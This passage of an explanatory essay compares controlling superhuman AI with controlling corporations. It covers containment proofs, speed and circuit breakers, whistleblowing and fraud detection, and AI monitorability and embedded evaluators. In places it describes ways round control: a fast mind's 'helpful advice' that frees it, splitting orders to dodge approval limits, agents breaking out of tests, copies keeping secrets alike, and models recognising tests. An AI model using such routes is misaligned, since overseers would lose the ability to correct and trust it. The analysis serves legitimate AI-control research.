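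Grace also argued that humans owe most of their power to what they share with one another. She compared Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of ordinary ability in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time. Grace concluded that people should not expect one system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

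Her evidence about IQ covers only a small part of the possible range, so we can't safely extend the pattern to the slow genius, which is more intelligent than any person who ever lived. The comparison between Alice and Bob is more useful, because it suggests what a single isolated mind would lack. But unlike Alice, the slow genius can read what humanity has already learned. Grace herself guessed that AI systems would absorb information and coordinate better than people.

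She also pointed out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant forecaster could not predict the weather far ahead. The persuasion experiment could indicate that there is also a limit to how persuasive short messages at human speed can be, though a stronger model might still outperform the debaters. But when two sides compete, even a small advantage can be enough to win.

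The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. According to the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they reject the assumption that more capable AI systems automatically become more powerful, and look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety. They favour several methods of control besides alignment, including audits, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The drug company would apply this principle by letting the slow genius propose molecules but not order chemicals.

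Rost's argument about corrigibility conflates being more capable than humans with being able to escape control. He assumed that a superintelligent AI would be more capable than any human, and so rejected the possibility that it might be unable to get round its constraints. But a brilliant prisoner may know exactly how the lock works and still be unable to reach it. Bengio is more careful. He says that deals between two sides work only when neither can defeat the other with high enough certainty, so the result depends on the balance of forces.

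People could still hand over the missing power voluntarily. AI Impacts describes a scenario in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people leave most decisions to them, and control of the future eventually passes to the AI. Rost similarly expects that legislators who saw an AI succeed in one field would lawfully give it authority over others. If the slow genius's first ten drugs were excellent, the company might well let it run its own trials.

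AI Impacts counters that people do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them at something. A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver still chooses the destination. However, the driver would notice arriving in the wrong town, while the company might not notice for years that the slow genius was neglecting a disease. Intelligence can therefore lead to power, in this case because people stop using their controls.

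### Can anyone prove that control is impossible?

All of these arguments allow exceptions, so they don't establish that a more intelligent AI *must* escape control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof that might seem to establish this.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could answer this correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

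Alfonseca and colleagues then imagined a program, *HaltHarm*, that does the following:

1. Run program *T* on input *I*.
2. If *T* stops, harm humans.

Since running *T* is harmless in itself, *HaltHarm* does harm exactly when *T* stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore also tell whether any program *T* will stop. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do harm. The paper assumes that a superintelligent AI could run any program, and concludes that nobody can compute a perfect strategy for containing it.

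The proof is valid, but *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the proof concerns a procedure that has to be right about all possible programs. No method can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers can also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. If *HaltHarm* had to abandon *T* after a million steps, for example, a checker could run *T* in isolation for a million steps and see whether it stopped.

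Under the paper's definition, a containment strategy must block the AI when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A checker that blocks every program it cannot show to be safe would fail this test because it would also stop some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through. The Linux operating system uses such a checker for small programs that users load into its core. Applying the same caution to the slow genius would mean losing some good medicines.

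Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They reject restricting the AI to programs that people can check, because they think such an AI could not help with problems as hard as epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that even an AI that surpassed people at every task they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary programs. CSER also concedes that people may be unable to predict a complex AI in practice. Today's language models, for example, are hard to predict because they are too complicated for anyone to follow. The halting problem is not the cause, since they perform a limited number of calculations for each word they produce.

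The proof applies equally to corporations. A chemical company could run a program *T* and empty a tank of acid into a river if *T* ever stops. No procedure can decide, for every possible *T*, whether the company will pollute the river, but an inspector can still lock the valve. The proof would cover even a company without computers because, as Turing remarked in a passage quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". The proof does not depend on intelligence either, because *HaltHarm* is only two lines long. It therefore gives no reason to think that an AI is harder to control than a company.

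Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, claims that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. He also objects that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, even in principle. But he grants that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. No corporation would meet his standard of complete safety, so the standard cannot show whether a superhuman AI is harder to control than a corporation.

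The slow genius can provide a counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone must defeat control. Suppose the company connects it only to the proof checker Lean and uses it to prove that the software in medical devices has no dangerous faults. Staff choose what it should prove, and they learn only whether Lean has accepted the proof. The slow genius cannot argue with them, and they do not need to understand its reasoning. They could still misstate what they want proved, which is Bengio's problem again, but they could correct the mistake as engineers correct other specifications.

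Few companies would pay for a superhuman AI and use it only for narrow tasks. They would want it to design medicines, advise executives and run laboratories, and much of that work is hard to check before it takes effect. Intelligence alone does not necessarily defeat control, but it makes control harder when people must act on an answer without being able to check it first or reverse its effects later.

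## Whether speed is what matters

The slow genius thinks better than anyone, but only at human speed. The reverse case is a mind that is ordinary except for its speed. Suppose a supermarket chain hands its purchasing to an AI system that is no cleverer than an average office worker but thinks 5,000 times faster. It orders goods, writes to suppliers and pays their invoices. Its supervisors could follow any piece of its reasoning if they had time to read it. But in one of their eight-hour days, this fast clerk does 5,000 days' work, or 20 years' work at 250 days a year.

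If the chain loses control of the fast clerk, cleverness can't be the reason. The loss wouldn't support the argument from kind either, because speed is a difference in amount. Speed would then be a separate reason to expect a superhuman AI to be harder to control than a corporation.

### Why hiring does not speed up thought

Corporations also do thousands of days' work in a day, by employing thousands of people. But they think no faster than their staff because, as Arbital puts it, "speed does not parallelize". When each step of a task depends on the one before, adding people doesn't speed it up.

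Suppose one worker would need 1,000 hours to find out why a supplier keeps overcharging. Reading documents takes 900 of those hours, and colleagues could share that work. The other 100 hours are a chain of inferences, each of which needs the previous result. With 900 people the company would finish in 101 hours, and with a million people it would still need more than 100. The fast clerk would do the whole job alone in 12 minutes.

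Extra people can even slow the work down. Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950.

AI systems face a similar limit when they add copies of themselves. In September 2026, *China Science Daily* described FormaTheoria, a system that translates published mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check. Running independent tasks in parallel was only 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time. One theorem depended on about 30,000 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependence among them was 458 layers deep. Faster thinking reduces the time each step in such a chain takes, which hiring more workers does not do.

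### Slow keepers and a slow chief executive

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could confine a very fast mind. He compared its situation to being confined to your own house, with a limited data link to keepers who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that, within years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of your keepers' time. Vinge was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines, examine what they produced and use it safely.

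The prisoner has plenty of time to plan, but the keepers decide how often to read the messages. If they read one a day, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to write each, but gets only one reaction a day to learn from. The fast clerk would have nearly 14 years per message. Most people could write a very good letter in 14 years, but they would still know only what earlier replies had revealed about the reader. A slow channel also made the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments less persuasive, though those models did not have years to prepare each reply.

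Vinge thought speed was the less important part of superintelligence. He called a fast but otherwise human mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thinking. By that reasoning, the fast clerk might never have an idea that takes genius. But many ways round a rule need only patience. If the supermarket requires approval for orders above £10,000, an ordinary office worker might think of splitting a large order into small ones, and the fast clerk could do this with 4,000 suppliers in a morning.

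Aguirre's thought experiment, which Import AI summarises, involves a smaller gap in speed and no prisoner. A chief executive runs at one fiftieth of his company's speed. During his eight-hour day, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. The staff can't wait that long for an answer, so they find well-meaning ways to decide things without him and gradually take over his authority. This can happen even if nobody is cleverer than the chief executive or wishes him harm.

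A gap of fifty to one is not unusual in corporations, however. A board of directors that meets five times a year also sees the company about once every ten weeks, and such boards still dismiss chief executives and turn down takeovers. They can do this because the company holds its largest decisions until they meet, and because auditors and managers who work at the company's pace act for them between meetings. The fast clerk's supervisors are more like a board that meets once every 20 years. The chief executive's story therefore shows that a slow controller must delegate, and must delegate more when the gap is larger.

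Owners may also choose to remove the people who slow decisions down. The business author Cheek argues in an extract from *No One Works Here* for removing humans from decisions that machines can make better and faster. A supermarket that waited for a manager to approve every order might lose the cheapest tomatoes to a rival that didn't wait.

### What a delay costs

How much a slow response matters depends on how fast the harm grows. If harm doubles every *d* hours and people respond after *t* hours, they meet it at

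2^(*t*/*d*)

times its original size. Suppose it doubles every hour. A response after 24 hours meets it 16,777,216 times larger, or about 17 million. An automatic halt after one hour meets it only doubled. If the harm instead grew by the same amount every hour, the 24-hour response would meet 24 times as much as the one-hour halt.

The formula contains only the ratio of the response time to the doubling time, not intelligence or speed of thought. If the process doubles every hour, responding after 12 hours instead of 24 makes the harm about 4,000 times smaller. Slowing the process so that it doubles every two hours has the same effect. People who can't react faster may still be able to slow the process.

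A computer worm called Slammer came close to this kind of growth in January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached around 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet. It was only 376 bytes long and did nothing but send copies of itself to random addresses, which jammed networks and put some cash machines out of service. No court or regulator can act in ten minutes. But Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and computers that had it were immune however fast the worm spread.

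Most of the tools societies use to control corporations are slow. An emergency court order issued within a day is quick by legal standards, but far too late to stop something that doubles every hour, and fines come even later. Controls that people set up in advance, such as licences, spending limits and software fixes, do not depend on a fast response.

### Knight Capital and circuit breakers

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, acted faster than the corporation could respond. The firm had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, where new orders triggered an old function that the firm no longer used. That function kept buying and selling shares without recording that it had already filled the orders.

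In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made some four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions and lost about $460 million. If the losses had built up evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have kept them to about $10 million.

Knight's staff were far more intelligent than the program, and they had the authority to switch it off. But they didn't know what was wrong, and while looking for the fault they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and the trading company Getco merged with it the next year.

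Stock exchanges deal with the difference in speed with circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index now stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes it for the day. In March 2020 the breakers stopped trading four times. They work whatever the cause of the fall, and the pause gives people time to find out what it is.

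A breaker has to measure the right thing, though. In 2012 individual shares also had breakers, which reacted to a 10 per cent move within five minutes. Of the 154 shares Knight traded, the Securities and Exchange Commission found only 37 in which the firm did most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. A limit on Knight's own purchases would have worked better. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it, and the commission later fined the firm $12 million for its weak controls. Breakers can also cause harm. China dropped its new market-wide breakers after four trading days in January 2016 because investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

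An enforced spending limit removes much of the danger of the fast clerk's speed. If the bank blocks the clerk's payments once they reach £50,000 in any hour, the clerk can spend at most £400,000 while its supervisors are away for eight hours, whether it thinks 50 or 5,000 times faster than they do. The chain would still have to set the limit low enough to survive the loss and high enough to stock its shelves.

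### How far the world sets the pace

Some people reply to fears about speed that most work involves waiting for something other than thought. Tomatoes take weeks to ripen however quickly anyone orders them. Suppose a task alternates between thinking for *h* hours and waiting for *w* hours. Thinking *s* times faster then makes the whole task

(*h* + *w*) / (*h*/*s* + *w*)

times as fast. The table applies this to the fast clerk, for tasks in which a person would think for an hour before each wait.

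| Wait after each hour of human thought | How many times faster the fast clerk finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 second, for a program to respond | about 2,100 |
| 1 hour, for a supplier to call back | 2.0 |
| 1 day, for a delivery to arrive | 1.04 |

While the clerk waits for a delivery, it can start thousands of other tasks, much as a company can by hiring more people. This raises its total output enormously, though it doesn't make any delivery arrive sooner.

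Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer turned this reply into a simulation in the November 2026 paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He wanted to know how much a superintelligent system gains when it still has to run experiments and get permission. In the model, an agent works through a pool of hypotheses as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis to test. With probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random.
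2. It runs the test, which takes the same time for every agent. In the digital scenarios a test takes 1 unit of time, and in the physical ones 100.
3. If the hypothesis proves useful, the agent keeps it, and this may open up others that depend on it.
4. At a checkpoint, authorisation makes the test take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one.

There are 100 real hypotheses, and most scenarios add useless ones. If a fraction *r* of the pool is useful, an agent's chance of picking a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. Luuk's "regular" agent has a *β* of 0.1 and his "superintelligent" one a *β* of 0.9. When 5 per cent of the pool is useful, the superintelligent agent has a 90.5 per cent chance and the regular agent 14.5 per cent, so the superintelligent agent finds useful hypotheses about six times as fast. Even when useful hypotheses are extremely rare,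 the advantage cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence. These are the average times the two agents needed to make every gain available to them.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70 per cent known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
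| Digital, 10 per cent known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with ten checkpoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10 per cent known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with ten checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The simulation varies how well agents choose, but not how fast they think. Choosing takes no time, so every agent thinks infinitely fast, and the regular agent can reasonably stand in for the fast clerk. If one time unit is a minute, the regular agent finishes in about 90 minutes in the digital world and about six days in the physical one. The physical world takes almost a hundred times as long because experiments there are slow, and faster thinking could not reduce the delay.

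Luuk concluded that checkpoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, they make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. But people who need time to react care about the absolute delay, which is 41 units for the superintelligent agent and about 56 for the regular one. Even with checkpoints, the superintelligent agent finishes in 51.5 units, well before the regular agent finishes without them, at 90.3.

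Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of his argument, not an empirical model of real AI systems. It leaves out competition between developers and the possibility that better instruments would speed up later experiments. Its most important assumption about control is that no agent ever bypasses a checkpoint, so the results show how much delay a working checkpoint causes, but not whether it would keep working. Luuk gives financial transfers at machine speed as an example of actions that could bypass his safeguards. For critical actions, he recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or approval from several people.

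Such approvals take up supervisors' time. If the fast clerk asks for one approval in each of its own working days, its supervisors receive 5,000 requests in one of theirs. At five minutes each, the chain would need 52 people who did nothing else. Letting the requests pile up would be safe but would lose most of the benefit of a fast clerk. The Swedish research institute RISE describes an experiment in which AI agents spent two weeks building a software product. The agents kept going in loops while they had to validate every intermediate result perfectly, and made progress only once they could leave some things imperfect. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to gradually weaken approval requirements.

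### The pace of AI in late 2026

Mathematics has almost none of the delays that Luuk relies on, because a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that turned this proof into 43.1 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean in 24 days, an average of about 21 lines a second.

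People had taken far longer to formalise much less. According to *China Science Daily*, 15 people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a single part of the classification. On 3 September 2026, the newspaper also reported that a FormaTheoria researcher thought a complete check of the classification was still a huge distance away. Axiom announced a complete check less than eight weeks later.

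This is strong evidence that AI can work faster than people expect where nothing outside the computer slows it down. It does not separate the effect of speed from other advantages, because the agents were also numerous and far better at mathematics than an office worker. They also had human help, as *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* lists 31 human contributors.

The project is also evidence against the idea that people lose control of anything that works too fast for them to follow. Nobody had to read 43 million lines, because Lean checked every logical step. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof before the formal version was complete, but a mistake in the code could not hurt anyone in the meantime. The fast clerk's payments, by contrast, take effect at once, and no program can check whether the chain needs 40 tonnes of tomatoes.

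Controllers also have to keep up as developers replace each system with a more capable one. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that slowing AI development would give institutions more time to react. But it also suggests that starting a period of rapid progress earlier could spread it over more years and make its fastest stretch easier to manage.

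Anthropic tried slowing down in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was surpassing people in one domain after another and that developers had to slow down enough to steer safely. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

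The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Anthropic's six-week pause to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Eli Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model gave a median delay of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. Much of the work that leads to more capable models continues during the pause, because Anthropic's other research goes on. A delay, like an extra employee, barely changes the finishing date unless it affects the steps that everything else is waiting for. But the estimate covers only capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, and it gets that time however little the pause delays dangerous capabilities.

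The forecasters expect more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

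Each company can adopt such a rule for itself, but, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, "None can slow the others." The exchanges' circuit breakers avoid this problem because they stop every trader at the same moment. AI developers have no comparable mechanism, so rivals may overtake a company that waits 90 days.

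## Whether escaping monitoring is what matters

The slow genius and the fast clerk both work under observation. Another view of control holds that observation matters more than cleverness or speed, and that people can control any entity they can monitor in time to act. After AI agents broke out of tests and reached real computer systems in the summer of 2026, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people cannot control what they cannot see. Verma's claim implies that monitoring is necessary for control, but the view described here also holds that it is sufficient.

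Suppose a paint company has 1,000 employees of ordinary ability and speed. Nobody outside can observe the company or trace anything back to it, and its staff never reveal what it does. It saves money by pouring used solvents into a river.

People downstream find dead fish but have no suspect. The authorities have no chance of catching the company, so no fine can meet the deterrence condition. Courts can't try the company, newspapers can't shame it, and shareholders know only what the managers tell them. This sealed firm would escape most of the controls on corporations even though it is no cleverer or faster than other paint makers. If a superhuman AI escaped the same controls because it went unobserved, its kind of intelligence would not explain the escape.

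The firm would not escape every control, however. A government could ban the solvent and police the few chemical plants that make it, so the sealed firm could not buy any. It could also cut off electricity to any business that refuses inspection. These measures work without anyone seeing inside the firm because they restrict things it needs. But they are crude, since a ban on the solvent also hurts honest paint makers.

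Watching an entity doesn't guarantee control over it either, because observers must also understand what they see and have the power to act on it. Staff could read every note the slow genius wrote without being able to judge its ideas, and the whole world could watch the United States ignore the 1986 judgment.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Real firms are much leakier than the sealed one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to an earlier version of the paper (2007), employees revealed 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 per cent, and the media and auditors 14 per cent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that polices American financial markets, revealed only 6 per cent.

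Most of these people were not looking for fraud as part of their job. Before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only about 35 per cent of cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half.

Employees often know the most about fraud but have little reason to report it. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that they "seem to lose from whistle blowing". But when the fraud is against the US government, an employee who brings evidence can receive part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

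To escape monitoring, the managers of a real company would therefore have to shut out many kinds of people at once. If they had silenced every employee but nobody else, other sources would still have revealed about four fifths of the frauds in the study.

### How much stays hidden

Those figures cover only discovered frauds. To estimate how many others there were, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, all of these companies came under suspicion. New auditors went through their accounts, while journalists and investors looked for similar frauds. Any fraud these companies had already begun was much more likely to come out than a similar fraud elsewhere.

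Let *a* be the share of Andersen's former clients at which someone discovered a fraud, and *b* the share among all other companies. The method makes two assumptions:

- Both groups had committed fraud equally often before the scandal.
- The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

The chance that ordinary scrutiny exposes a fraud is then *b*/*a*. For example, if investigators found fraud at 30 of every 1,000 former clients and at 10 of every 1,000 other companies, the chance would be one in three.

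The study compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Dyck and colleagues used four overlapping measures of fraud.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | 21 | 29 per cent |
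| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34 per cent |
| Securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47 per cent |
| Misconduct that led to SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52 per cent |

Their best estimate of the chance of detection is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. It combines the two measures that new auditors were most likely to affect. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later discovered. Dividing that by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent committing securities fraud, whether or not it was discovered, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

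The assumption that both groups were equally dishonest holds up fairly well. On eight measures, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, they found no statistically significant difference. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is almost certainly false, but correcting it would only lower the estimated chance of detection. The frauds were alleged, and the companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. The study also covers only financial deception from about 20 years ago, and pollution or dangerous products may be easier or harder to hide.

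If the estimate is roughly right, societies keep corporations in check while missing about two frauds in three. Partial monitoring can work because companies that cheat usually do so repeatedly. If each fraud separately has a one in three chance of discovery, a company that commits three has a 70 per cent chance of exposure, and one that commits ten has a 98 per cent chance. But a single irreversible act gives only one chance of discovery, and even certain discovery would be too late if it came afterwards.

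### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that kept emissions low during official tests but let them rise on the road. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen engineers and managers who knew about the emissions cheating kept it secret for years. Official tests did not reveal it, but outsiders did. A small team at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit research group, used portable equipment to measure cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. Regulators then ran their own tests and threatened to withhold approval of the next year's diesel models. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

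The researchers could uncover Volkswagen's secret from exhaust in the open air, without seeing inside the company. Similarly, the sealed firm could be caught once someone traced the solvents in the river to its paint. An entity that affects the world usually leaves external evidence, which investigators can find without understanding how the entity thinks. But Volkswagen's secret lasted about seven years. Monitoring that slow can lead to punishment and stop further harm, but it comes too late to protect people who have already breathed the fumes.

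### The arithmetic of secrets

Now suppose the sealed firm's employees can talk to outsiders, and all 1,000 know about the solvents. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of telling someone in any given year, and they decide independently. If *n* people each have a probability *q* of talking, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *n* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.001, the chance of exposure within a year is about 63 per cent, even though each employee is almost certain to stay quiet. The table compares this with smaller groups, and with a firm that has replaced its staff with 1,000 copies of one AI system that all make the same decision.

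| Who knows | Exposure within one year | Exposure within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees | 63 per cent | more than 99.9 per cent |
| 100 employees | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 10 employees | 1.0 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000 copies that decide alike | 0.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

If one copy keeps the secret, they all do, so a thousand copies are no more likely to reveal it than a single employee. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the chance that an employee or an AI system would talk. But the whole difference between the first row and the last comes from whether they decide independently. It does not depend on the copies being clever or fast, or on any power they might gain by acting together.

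Independence also explains why rewards for whistleblowers can be so effective. If a reward doubles each employee's chance of talking from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the chance of exposure within a year rises from 63 to 86 per cent. Doubling the copies' chance of talking raises the chance of exposure only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Real employees are less independent than the calculation assumes. They share managers, fears and loyalties, which may be why so many people at Volkswagen kept quiet. Copies of an AI system are also less uniform than it assumes, because they receive different instructions and their output is partly random. If 1,000 copies behaved like 50 independent people, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 5 per cent. The chances of exposure for a human workforce and an AI one could therefore be much closer than 63 and 0.1 per cent.

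Similarity can also help the people in charge. If developers trained a system well enough that it had a 90 per cent chance of reporting illegal dumping, the paint company's copies would be more likely than its 1,000 employees to expose the dumping within a year. But all the copies share that probability, so if the developers have misjudged it, the other 999 copies provide no protection. In a human workforce, misjudging any one person hardly matters.

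### What makes AI easier to watch

In some ways people can observe an AI system far better than a corporation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence includes its actions and outputs. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, lists four places to look:

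- **Actions.** What the system does in the outside world.
- **Written reasoning.** The text it produces while working through a task.
- **Messages.** What it sends to other AI systems.
- **Internal activations.** The numbers inside the model as it computes.

A paint company's managers can talk on the way to their cars and agree to dump solvents, with no record of the conversation. If AI copies ran the company, their operator could log every word they read, wrote and sent to one another. No person could read the whole log, especially if the copies thought as fast as the fast clerk. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning.

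Developers can also repeat a test as often as they like. If a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 300 runs. An employer cannot test a purchasing manager 300 times under identical conditions. Because the copies are so similar, a test of one is also evidence about all the others, whereas a purchasing manager's honesty is little evidence that the head of waste disposal is honest.

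Researchers can identify some of what a model represents from its internal activations, but they cannot yet read its plans as an auditor reads accounts. Even this partial access is an advantage over monitoring a corporation, because no court can examine an employee's brain this way.

AISI concluded that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. It also found that these methods depend on features that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate if those features disappear. Its experts disagreed about whether monitoring a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

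The main doubt is that a test is less informative when the model suspects it is being tested, and AISI noted that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. In December 2026, AISI reported signs from its own pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

Who can see the evidence matters as much as how much there is. Logs and test results sit on the developer's computers, and the developer decides what to publish. The developer may therefore be able to examine its AI system while outsiders can see little of what the developer itself does.

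### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside experts often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Final tests also show little about how a company uses its models internally or responds to worrying behaviour.

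In September 2026 Amodei called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the models are used and talk to staff. At the sealed firm, the equivalent would be letting inspectors walk around the factory instead of handing them a tin of paint.

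The following month, Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic keeps some material private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

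Two reports from November show what the arrangement can achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but said publicly that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

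OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo will have access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. It may explain publicly what limited its work.

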